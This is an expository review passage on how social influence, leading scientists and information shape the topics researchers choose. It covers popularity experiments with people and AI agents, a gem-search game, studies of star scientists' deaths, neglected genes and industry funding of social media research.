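In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 participants false popularity counts that swapped the popular songs with the unpopular ones. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the market as a whole did not simply settle into the inverted order.

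### AI agents choosing economics papers

Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, adapted the Music Lab design to research papers, with AI agents as the readers. Each of 1,000 agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, without a separate list of authors. Each agent then chose which papers to read in full, with no limit on the number. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none remembered any earlier choices.

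The agents formed ten communities of 100 and chose one after another. In five communities, each agent saw how many earlier members had chosen each paper. In the other five, agents saw no counts.

| Outcome | No counts shown | Counts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once, all five communities together | 90 | 73 |
| Papers chosen at least once, average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
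| Papers that received 80 percent of choices, average community | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Gini coefficient, average community | 0.753 | 0.844 |

If some of the 114 papers shared all the choices equally and the rest got none, a Gini coefficient of 0.753 would mean that about 28 papers were chosen, and 0.844 would mean about 18. Agents who saw counts also chose fewer papers, which could by itself have left more papers unread. Chupilkin therefore randomly discarded choices until every community had the same total, and the gap in concentration remained.

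The counts mostly reinforced favorites that the agents already shared. The overall rankings of papers with and without visible counts had a correlation of 0.953, where 1 would mean an identical order, and every agent in both conditions chose one particular paper. But each ranking pools five communities, so a paper's good luck in one community could cancel out its bad luck in another. Early luck did last within communities. If a paper was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents, it was 3.1 points more popular among the other 90 when they could see the counts, and only 0.2 points when they could not.

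A second experiment tested the effect of early luck. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal and set up 20 new communities of ten agents, arranged in pairs. In one community of each pair, ten randomly selected papers started with five fake selections, and the other ten started with none. The partner community reversed this. Agents chose a paper 60 percent of the time when it had the head start and 14.45 percent of the time without it. The advantage was slightly larger among the last five agents than among the first five.

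Because the same papers appeared both with and without a head start, their quality cannot explain the difference. But the display was unusually stark, since ten papers showed five selections and the other 104 showed zero, including some that nearly every agent would normally have picked. An agent might reasonably have inferred that earlier readers had rejected every paper showing zero. A small head start would probably matter less in a field where most topics already have some following.

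The figures also don't carry over directly to economists. Copies of one model have much more similar tastes than people do, which may be why the favorites were so stable. The agents' choices were weakly correlated with how often other researchers had cited the papers (0.29 without counts) and almost uncorrelated with how often people had downloaded them (0.04).

### When a fairly good option stops the search

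In the experiments so far, a count of people's choices can mislead because it gives little information about their reasons. Accurate information can also narrow a search. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) named this problem after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

The experimenters recruited 180 participants in Vienna to play a game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60 percent of the time), a ruby (20 percent) or a diamond (20 percent). Players took turns choosing a mountain and could see where earlier players had gone. Once all five had chosen, they all saw what the chosen mountains contained and chose again. Players who picked the same mountain each received the full value of its gem. In some rounds, the experimenters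 revealed the contents of one mountain at the start.

In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Suppose everyone knows where a ruby is. An unexplored mountain is worth 4 on average, so a player who explores one can expect to give up 2 in the first period. She has a one in five chance of finding a diamond, which would be worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period, so she can expect to gain 1 then. Exploring therefore leaves her 1 worse off on average than taking the ruby. But each of the other four players can also expect to gain 1, because they can all switch to any diamond she finds, so the group would benefit if she explored.

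The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Compared with rounds that began with no information, revealing a ruby lowered the group's earnings by about 5 percent and the share of unknown mountains explored by 39 percentage points. In rounds with a diamond to find, revealing a ruby also lowered the chance that anyone found the diamond by about 56 percentage points. Revealing a topaz made no clear difference, while revealing a diamond greatly raised earnings.

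Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 points instead of 39. When only the first player could earn anything, revealing a ruby made no difference, because players had to spread out anyway. This fits the argument that competition for credit can push researchers away from a crowded direction.

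Hoelzemann and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on APOA1 and did not identify the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, turned up only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991. Researchers had published a similar number of papers on the two diseases.

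Across several thousand diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were about 11 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. Some of these diseases may have had no better gene to find. But even among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, it came later for those with a moderately promising early lead, which is harder to explain by a lack of better genes.

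A leader who shows that a direction works fairly well may have the same effect as the ruby, causing the search to stop too early even if nobody is misled.

### Similar ideas without copying

Researchers can also converge when they cannot see each other's choices. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from AI agents built with five language models and five agent designs. Each run began with five published papers from one of 155 research areas, with instructions to propose something novel. The agents did not see the ideas from other runs.

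To measure variety, Tang and Yang converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar subjects, and calculated the average distance between pairs. Within a research area, the average was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, so using several models did not remove the gap. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of the five models, and the other four were fairly small open-weight models.

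The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (a distance of 0.322) than were later human papers that cited at least one of them (0.410). That comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, because a paper can cite another in passing while being about something else. The AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of the following year's most common keywords in their fields, while the human papers covered 36.5 percent. About 90 percent of the AI ideas contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5 percent included a new question.

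If many researchers take suggestions from systems like these, their topics may become more alike without anyone following a leader or copying a colleague. Paper counts alone could not distinguish this from herding.

### What a count leaves out

These experiments show that early visibility can redirect attention, even when it is accidental. An influential essay also gives a topic arguments and a respected name, and none of the experiments measured the effect of either. An experimenter could test the effect of the name by giving researchers the same agenda document, with or without a famous author's name, and comparing what they work on afterwards.

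The participants also had little to lose. The songs were free, the gem hunters earned about €15 for an hour, and Chupilkin's agents never had to read the papers they chose. A doctoral student may spend five years on a topic, so she has more reason to examine it for herself, but also more reason to worry about being the only person working on it. It is hard to say which of these would matter more.

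No one in the urn task or Music Lab gained directly from making the same choice as other people. This makes copying easier to detect, but it leaves out the shared software, data and expertise that can justify convergence. So a narrower range of choices in these experiments is not evidence that a real field has become too narrow.

### Hiding popularity

The obvious remedy is to stop showing people what is popular. In Chupilkin's experiment, communities without counts collectively covered 17 more papers than those with counts. A milder option is to keep the counts but list items in random order, since Music Lab's downloads were less concentrated when the songs were not ranked. A website could also, much as Banerjee proposed, reveal the counts only after readers had chosen for themselves.

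Hiding counts takes away an imperfect but helpful filter from human readers, who face far more papers than they can look through. Chupilkin's design could not detect this drawback. Every agent received all 114 abstracts and spent no time reading the papers, so the counts saved it no work.

Researchers also need to know where others are working if they want to avoid them. The ambitious scientists in Kitcher's model leave a crowded direction because they can see the crowd. The gem hunters spread out under strict competition because they could see which mountains other players had taken. Without that information, researchers might all independently choose the same direction, each thinking that few others had noticed it.

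Delaying results involves a similar trade-off. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend holding back intermediate findings unless there is strong evidence that a project is among the best, but people often cannot tell a good project from one of the best at the time.

The gem experiment gives a rough estimate of the effects of a blanket delay. Revealing a diamond raised a group's earnings by 44.5 percentage points of the maximum possible, while revealing a ruby lowered them by 3.1. Since the two are equally common, a policy of openness that always revealed one random mountain would raise average earnings by about 8 points. But it would also make groups about 10 points less likely to find a diamond, the equivalent of a breakthrough, when there was one.

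Informal leaders would keep much of their influence even if a website removed its counts, because their essays and reputations would still be visible. Chupilkin suggests testing recommendations that highlight underexplored papers, or dividing a search among agents so that each covers a different part. Both would broaden attention without hiding what others have chosen, but whoever decided which overlooked papers to recommend would also be steering the field.

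## What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

The early death of a leading scientist lets researchers study that person's influence on a field, since they cannot remove a leader by experiment and the timing of such a death usually has little to do with how the research is going. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) used the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists to study how they had affected the work of others, including people who had never worked with them.

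The title of Azoulay and colleagues' "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" alludes to the physicist Max Planck's view that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Studies of scientific revolutions have found little support for this idea, since older scientists seem to accept revolutionary theories about as readily as younger ones. Kevin Zollman, the philosopher who simulated communication among scientists, suggested a reason for its appeal in Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019). When a journal rejects your paper, he said, it is comforting to imagine "some evildoer behind the scenes". Azoulay and colleagues studied everyday research instead of revolutions because a famous scientist may have more influence when there is no decisive result to change people's minds.

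### Comparing fields that lost a star with fields that did not

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 percent of the profession. These "stars" qualified through large grants, high citation counts, many patents, membership of a national academy or a prestigious award. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still publishing or winning grants, at a median age of 61. At least 185 died suddenly, and 229 died after a long illness.

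The team next defined each star's subfields. They started with every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the place that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, they used a tool in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to find related articles. The tool compares the words in titles and abstracts and the subject headings that the library's indexers assign. Each paper and its related articles made up one subfield. The team did not define subfields by citations or co-authorship because a star's death might change both.

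Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers and therefore 12 subfields. For one of the papers, a 1998 article in *Science* on how yeast forms spores, the tool found 72 related articles. Some were by his collaborators and others by people he may never have met. Together, the 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, most of which barely overlapped.

For each paper by a star who had died, the team looked for control papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations if the two stars were no more than five years apart in age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten matches, including one on hepatitis C. The team built subfields around all the matches in the same way, which gave 31,142 control subfields. At the time of the death, the subfields of stars who had died averaged about 76 papers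 and the control subfields about 77, although the matching had not required similar sizes.

Azoulay and colleagues then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in subfields that lost a star with the change over the same period in control subfields. Suppose two subfields each produce 10 papers a year. After the star of one dies, its output falls to 9, while the other's falls to 8.3. The first subfield now produces 8 percent more papers than expected from the comparison (9/8.3 ≈ 1.08), even though both have shrunk. In the real subfields, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but it declined more slowly where the star had died. The increases below are therefore relative to the controls.

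The full model also controls for the calendar year, the age of the subfield and permanent differences between subfields. In the model, losing its star multiplies a subfield's expected number of papers by *e*^*β*, a change of 100(*e*^*β* − 1) percent.

The method works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the death. They followed similar paths before it, which is reassuring. A star with a long illness might have had time to choose successors, but the main results also held for sudden deaths alone.

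### Who left and who arrived

After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 percent. The number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, though the data are consistent with anything from about 3 to 15 percent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Because co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the papers, the total still rose by 5.2 percent, though that increase could be due to chance. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, shifted in much the same way. Both changes grew over the following years.

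Azoulay and colleagues calculated what share of each author's earlier work belonged to the subfield. They found that most of the growth in new papers came from people who had done little or no work there, rather than from the star's rivals. These newcomers were not necessarily new to science.

| Papers by people who had never published with the star | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6% |
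| Least-cited quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Top 25 percent by citations, excluding the top 5 | +13% |
| Top 5 percent, excluding the top 1 | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |
| Papers citing earlier work in the subfield | −2% (could be chance) |
| Papers citing no earlier work in the subfield | +14% |

The newcomers worked on the subfield's main topics. The number of papers closely related to the star's own rose by 12 percent, while the number of more distant ones did not increase. The newcomers drew on different literature and more recent work, but they didn't generally overturn what the subfield had believed.

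They also published no more in total than before. Their extra papers in the dead star's subfields replaced papers they would otherwise have written in other areas, so some other subfields presumably lost papers. A star's presence therefore affected which subfields these researchers worked in more than how much they published.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

A star could keep newcomers out by rejecting their grant applications or papers. But only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH review panels in the five years before they died, and only three edited journals. An earlier study of 112 stars counted about five panel members, so three may be an undercount, but either number is too small to explain the results. Private advice to editors or funders wouldn't appear in membership lists, though.

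Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They divided the subfields at the median by how often other researchers had cited the star. After the star died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 percent in the half where the star was cited more and 4 percent in the other half. Outsiders may have held back without anyone blocking them, because they expected the star to get the credit, as in Rubin and Schneider's model.

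Two other results make this explanation less certain. The gap was wider when the team divided the subfields by the star's grant funding, with a rise of 18 percent in the upper half and 1 percent in the lower. A well-funded scientist's death may leave more money for other people, who would then enter for reasons unrelated to reputation. In the online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues also looked separately at an "elite of the elite" of national academy members and Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators. If fame deters outsiders, the deaths of these scientists should have produced some of the largest increases. The estimated increase was only 3 percent, though the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with anything from a 7 percent fall to a 14 percent rise.

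Age doesn't explain the pattern well either. The sociologist James Evans argues in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that well-known scholars face pressure to return to the work that made them famous. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) criticizes that research for assuming that the end of mandatory retirement had made the American research workforce older, without measuring researchers' ages directly. In the star-death study, most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and the deaths of older stars made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fields change mainly when their oldest members are gone.

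Entry into a subfield also depended on the people the star left behind. Azoulay and colleagues tested this among the more highly cited stars, using three measures of how close-knit the subfield was and three of how much its insiders controlled funding and journals. They had no full record of journal editors, so they counted the editorials that the star's collaborators had written.

| Measure | Rise in papers by non-collaborators, lower half | Upper half |
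|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
| Share of citations that stayed within the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Tendency of co-authors to form closed groups | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH review panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Entry was weaker in the upper half of subfields on every measure. The six measures overlap, so the table provides less evidence than six separate tests would, and the team described the differences between close-knit and looser subfields as statistically insignificant. The fall of 8 percent is especially uncertain because few stars had collaborators on review panels. These results are correlations, and close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways. The results suggest that a leader's informal influence can continue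 after death when former colleagues hold formal power.

### What the star had given colleagues

The fall in collaborators' papers could mean that they had depended on the star's ideas or on the star's connections. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang had already tried to separate the two in *Superstar Extinction* (2010). They identified 112 stars who died suddenly at 67 or younger, and compared their co-authors with similar scientists whose own star collaborators had lived. The study covered 5,267 co-authors, all with posts at American medical schools. It gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals to account for quality.

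On this measure, the co-authors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The lower figure counts only papers written without the star, so the end of joint projects does not explain the whole decline. The decline took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the co-authors were still using the star's last ideas or were still funded by existing grants.

After a star's death, the drop in a co-author's output depended more on how similar their research was than on the star's connections. Output fell by about 17 percent among the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, compared with 6 percent among the rest. Co-authors of the most highly cited stars also seemed to lose more, though the evidence for that was weak. *Superstar Extinction* found no clear extra loss among co-authors of stars with ties to NIH review panels, or among the stars' former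 trainees, the groups that should have suffered most if connections had mattered most. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang concluded that the stars had been an important source of ideas, but acknowledged that they could not rule out that the stars had also helped co-authors with journal editors.

The two studies together suggest that stars also kept their collaborators working in the stars' subfields. After a star died, collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in those subfields, but their total output fell by less than a tenth. The comparison is rough because the studies used different samples and measures, but the gap would make sense if many collaborators had moved some of their work to other subfields.

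Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, found that the loss to co-authors varied with how close their interests were to those of the scientist who died. They followed 9,263 pairings of a co-author with one of 63 life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1995 and 2008, and measured the distance between two scientists' interests by comparing the journals each published in and the other journals those journals cited. The 40 percent of co-authors with the closest interests had 11 percent fewer papers after the death than the middle group, and 18 percent fewer when Si and Wang weighted papers by journal. The most distant 15 percent also had fewer papers, by 13.5 percent, but no clear fall on the weighted measure.

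Si and Wang think that close colleagues lose ideas they could have built on, while distant ones lose a skill they cannot easily replace. The finding about close colleagues is the better supported of the two and agrees with the earlier study. A formal test of whether the closest and most distant colleagues lost more than those in between was inconclusive. The study covers only co-authors, so it does not test whether outsiders enter after a death. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) does not provide an independent test either, because it reuses the same 3,076 subfields for a different purpose.

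### Whether entry made the science better

The rise in highly cited papers is the best evidence that outsiders brought something valuable, but citations are an imperfect measure of value. These outsiders were unusually likely to become stars later, and some of the citations may reflect that later fame. Even if the new papers were better than what the subfield would otherwise have produced, the outsiders had left other work to write them, and nobody knows how valuable that work would have been.

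Azoulay and colleagues concluded in a working paper first issued in 2015 that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long" but are probably still good for science overall. In the final version, they called the implications for society ambiguous and declined to recommend policies. They pointed out that limiting entry can help a young field build on shared assumptions and methods, and that the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on. On this view, the same leader might help a field when it is new and hold it back later. The subfields that grew most after a death were those where the star had already been losing momentum.

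A star scientist's death also ends their own research, may close their laboratory, and makes grants available to others. Outsiders might enter because more is left to discover, even if the star had never intimidated them. This explanation fits less well with the finding that established rivals did not take over, since they should have been best placed to pick up unfinished problems, but it could still explain part of the increase. Useful comparisons would include leaders who gave up a subject while remaining active elsewhere, and fields where entry fell during the leader's lifetime, as the mathematician William Thurston described in his own.

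The results come from the life sciences, where most researchers work in medium-sized groups within small, fairly separate subfields, and may not apply elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues warned against extending them to pure mathematics, where teams are very small, or to particle physics, where they are enormous. They expected insiders to take over more often where research depends on scarce equipment, and outsiders to enter more easily where people work alone. Subfields built around large clinical trials, the nearest biomedical equivalent to particle physics, showed effects of similar size, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

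Research on physicists gives only indirect evidence of what happens when a leading scientist dies. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) examined papers in the American Physical Society's journals and found that people who often worked with or cited superstars published more and received more citations than other physicists. The advantage disappeared once the analysis left out papers written with the superstars. The study did not use deaths or any other natural experiment, so it cannot show whether the superstars helped these physicists or merely attracted people already likely to do well.

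## What publication records show about crowding and neglect

Studies of leading scientists' deaths show the influence those scientists had on a few thousand small subfields. Publication records cover far more of science and show which topics researchers crowd into and which they neglect. These records are weaker evidence about leadership, because most studies of them measure how concentrated research is without identifying a leader as the cause.

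### How often researchers try something new

*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) measured how adventurous biomedical researchers are. It used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's collection, and counted two chemicals as linked if they appeared in the same abstract. A link could repeat an old one, join two known chemicals for the first time, or involve a chemical new to the literature.

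Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 percent of links between chemicals repeated known links, 12.4 percent joined known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed over the period, even though the number of untried links for every known link rose from 22 to 188. Foster and colleagues inferred that researchers had become more attached to familiar links over time.

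The 85.8 percent figure probably exaggerates researchers' caution. A link can be new only once, but researchers can repeat it thousands of times, often for good reasons such as checking a result. Most untried pairs of chemicals may also be unrelated. The lack of change is stronger evidence of caution, because if even a small, steady fraction of the untried links were worth studying, the number of good opportunities grew enormously and researchers did not respond.

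Papers that introduced something new received more citations on average, though their citations also varied more. But riskier projects are more likely to produce nothing publishable, and those failures do not appear in MEDLINE. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often risky projects would have to succeed to earn as many citations, on average, as safe ones.

| What the paper contains | Average citations | Chance of success needed to break even |
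|---|---|---|
| Only links already in the literature | 8.38 | (baseline) |
| At least one new link, no new chemicals | 11.00 | 76% of the baseline chance |
| At least one new chemical | 12.90 | 65% of the baseline chance |

They doubted that risky projects succeed that often. If they were right, a researcher who wants as many citations as possible should stay with familiar links, whatever anyone else is doing. Some may take risks in the hope of exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and links more often than other researchers.

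A research strategy that helps a scientist's career can slow discovery in the field. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, compared researchers' actual strategies with simulated alternatives. The science writer Philip Ball explains that they used papers from 1976 to 2010 and measured efficiency by the number of experiments needed to find a given share of the links now known. Researchers favored central, well-studied molecules, and this preference grew stronger over the years. The efficient strategies instead became riskier as a field matured, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). Many nearby experiments succeed in a new field, but later most of the easy links have already been found.

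This measure of efficiency treats all links as equally valuable and counts only those that somebody eventually found. As Ball points out, working out how a known drug acts can be very useful without adding a link. Rzhetsky and colleagues therefore show that researchers were slow to map this network, but not necessarily that they were slow to make useful discoveries.

Researchers may also stay close to what they know because they hear about related findings first. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* found that scientists combined facts about compounds, genes and diseases at a higher rate when those facts started out closer together in the citation network.

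### Genes that researchers leave alone

Neglected directions are easier to identify among human genes than in most of science, because there is a nearly complete list of the options, about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and some independent evidence of which ones matter. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined 36 data sources on these genes and found that 5 percent of the genes accounted for half of the publications.

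The most-studied genes received 13 times as much attention as the least-studied, but were only three to five times as likely to show signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait in genome-wide surveys. This comparison is rough, because it is hard to say how much extra attention a gene should get for being three times as likely to matter. Individual cases are sometimes clearer. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, yet researchers were slow to investigate what it did.

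How much researchers publish about a gene depends heavily on how easy it once was to study. Stoeger and colleagues could predict how genes ranked by number of publications, with a correlation of 0.61, using 15 physical and biological features such as the gene's length and how much of its product cells make. Genes studied early also continued to get more attention. The 16 percent of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015, or about five times as much per gene as the rest.

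This looks like cumulative advantage, but researchers may have found the most important genes first. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) found signs of both in three decades of research on baker's yeast. Researchers tended to study important subjects earlier, but they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones. Early leads were still not permanent, since the most heavily studied subjects changed more often than chance would predict.

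Some neglected genes are probably still difficult to study. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. The less-studied genes were typically about a quarter as active and tended to be active in fewer tissues, which makes experiments harder. They had also changed more during evolution, which could mean they matter less, since mutations in essential genes tend to die out.

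Difficulty can't explain all of the neglect, though. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27 percent of genes had never had a full publication, but that data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83 percent of those. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, looked for the point at which researchers lose interest. In 148 studies that measured the activity of many genes at once, 18,295 genes showed a change in at least one experiment, but the titles and abstracts mentioned only 161 of them.

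An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, so researchers had to choose which to name. The 18,295 genes found in the experiments were about as well studied as human genes in general, while the 161 named in abstracts were much better studied. The experiments had turned up plenty of little-studied genes, but the researchers left them out when they wrote up the results.

Researchers may pass over less-studied genes more for lack of shared tools than for fear of being ignored. Since 2001, papers on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations, although Richardson and colleagues found no clear gain for large-scale studies. Among the yes-or-no characteristics they tested, the best predictor of whether researchers would mention a gene was whether a public catalog offered a plasmid for it, a ring of DNA that laboratories use to work with the gene. Such tools make it reasonable for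 each laboratory to choose a familiar gene. But laboratories make tools for the genes they already study, so unfamiliar genes stay hard to work on.

### Why large fields may be slow to change

When a field grows, one might expect its most influential work to change faster. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found the opposite. They analyzed more than 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and almost 1.8 billion citations. ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging* gives their figures for electrical engineering:

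| Papers published per year | Citations going to the top 1 percent of papers | Citations going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 9% | 44% |
| About 100,000 | 17% | 20% |

In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less, and the few new papers that joined it rose quickly rather than gradually attracting attention. Chu told Axios, in *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), that their success was "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". A researcher facing 100,000 new papers a year cannot read them all, so she may rely on well-known papers or on authors she has heard of. If so, informal leaders may have more influence in large fields than in small ones. But papers might also rise quickly because they are obviously good.

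Fields tend to get older as they get larger, so the cause is hard to identify. A young field may try many ideas, settle on a productive set and then grow because those ideas work. Chu and Evans acknowledged that they could not rule this out. Physics Today's *It's all too much* considers another possibility, that many of the most-cited papers describe useful methods. The most-cited paper of all, from 1951, introduced a way to measure protein, and papers like it gain more citations as the number of scientists grows. That would be justified convergence, but the article concludes that it does not explain the pattern in physics.

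### Popular within a narrow circle

A topic can attract many citations before many independent groups have tested it. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang and co-authors followed 28,504 biomedical subfields that Azoulay and colleagues had defined for their research on star scientists. They measured how far each subfield's influence had spread, partly by how closely collaboration linked its authors to the people citing them. A subfield had low social diffusion if its citations came mainly from its authors' circle.

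Kang and co-authors defined a collapse as a two-year drop in citations that ranked among the worst 0.5 percent of all the changes they measured. By this definition, 4,480 subfields collapsed. The odds of collapse were 74 percent higher for subfields with social diffusion one standard deviation below average than for those one standard deviation above, though the data are consistent with anything from 44 to 111 percent. Whether the citing papers were on similar subjects mattered less.

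Research on repairing the heart with stem cells is an extreme example. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group reported that the heart contained many stem cells of its own, which might regenerate muscle after a heart attack. Citations to the paper rose rapidly for five years, but most came from a narrow circle of researchers. Others could not replicate the group's findings, and by 2018, amid allegations of fabricated data, journals had retracted more than 30 papers. Scientists who had studied heart regeneration more carefully also suffered. Anversa's influence was partly formal, since he sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals, reviewed hundreds of papers for one of them and advised part of the National Institutes of Health.

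Subfields were more likely to collapse when star scientists had written a larger share of the papers. This correlation is some of the most direct evidence about leaders in the publication records, but it doesn't show that stars cause collapses. Stars may be drawn to exciting topics that would have been unstable without them. The subfields that collapsed had also been cited unusually often beforehand, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal.

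Researchers who began publishing in a subfield shortly before it collapsed published less over the next ten years than those who had entered earlier, although the early entrants may have had more secure careers anyway. More than 80 percent of the collapsed subfields still received new grants afterwards, which may have kept researchers on topics that others had lost interest in.

### Departments and advisors

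Researchers take their topics with them when they change jobs. In *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) analyzed the hiring of 5,032 computer science faculty at 205 departments in the United States and Canada, and the titles of about 200,000 papers. They found evidence that hiring helped spread five popular topics between departments.

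They then simulated how ideas would spread through the same hiring network. Ideas from prestigious departments spread faster and further than equally good ideas from elsewhere, because those departments train so many of the people other departments hire. This advantage comes from a model, and it depends on hiring, which is a formal power rather than informal leadership. Prestige doesn't always work this way in practice, as the sociology departments that developed their own specialties show.

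Advisors may also pass on a general approach to choosing topics. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish more. The number of fields grows roughly as *N*^*β*, where *N* is the number of papers, so a higher *β* means a broader career. For Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, *β* was 0.72, so doubling his papers multiplied his fields by about 1.65. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, *β* was 0.23, which gives a factor of about 1.17.

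Among 87,840 scientists whose advisors were known, those whose advisors worked in many fields tended to do so themselves. The resemblance was weaker for an advisor's later students, which Lin and colleagues attribute to mentors losing influence as their careers advance. But students may choose advisors who already share their tastes. Students and advisors also usually work in the same discipline, where everyone may enter a similar number of fields. Because the study measured only how many fields people enter, it does not show that students adopt their advisors' agendas.

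### What it cost to stay with old work

The rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, suggests that researchers can do poorly by ignoring a popular new direction, and that following others is therefore not mostly a mistake. Most machine learning researchers considered such networks impractical until 2012, when one called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough result on an image-recognition test.

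Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, in the decade before the change, and followed them through 2022. For each year, they scored how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers at the same conference that year.

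After 2012, each extra 10 points of similarity was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower but 0.28 more papers a year, after adjusting for past performance and collaborators. The drop in rank was close to zero until 2015 and reached about 2.8 points by 2022, so researchers had a few years to wait and see. The most productive researchers changed least, which may have been sensible because they had the most output to lose by starting again.

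Old topics going out of fashion accounted for only about a fifth of the loss. Even among papers on the same topic, those by researchers who had moved less from their earlier work received fewer citations. The evidence is weaker in Bao and colleagues' comparison of 926 pairs of similar researchers, where the difference in impact was only about one percentile point and could be due to chance. The similarity score also does not distinguish people who stayed with old methods from those who had worked on neural networks all along. Staying with the older methods in particular may therefore have reduced impact by more than these results show.

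Leaders may have sped up the change. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, and over the next decade the topics at ICML and NeurIPS became more like those at ICLR. But AlexNet had also provided public evidence that deep learning worked, much like the discovery of a diamond in the gem experiment. Researchers who trusted that evidence would have moved in the same direction whether or not they admired LeCun and Bengio.

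### Money, data and AI tools

Companies can also shape a field by deciding who gets funding or access to their data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 percent of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

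These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms shape what happens on them. There were nearly twice as many papers on the first topic as on the second, though each received about half as many citations. The companies may have changed researchers' priorities or supported people who already had suitable ones, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell which. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the support, measured in years of funding and collaboration. Someone counting papers could easily see such a group as informal leaders whose arguments had won people over.

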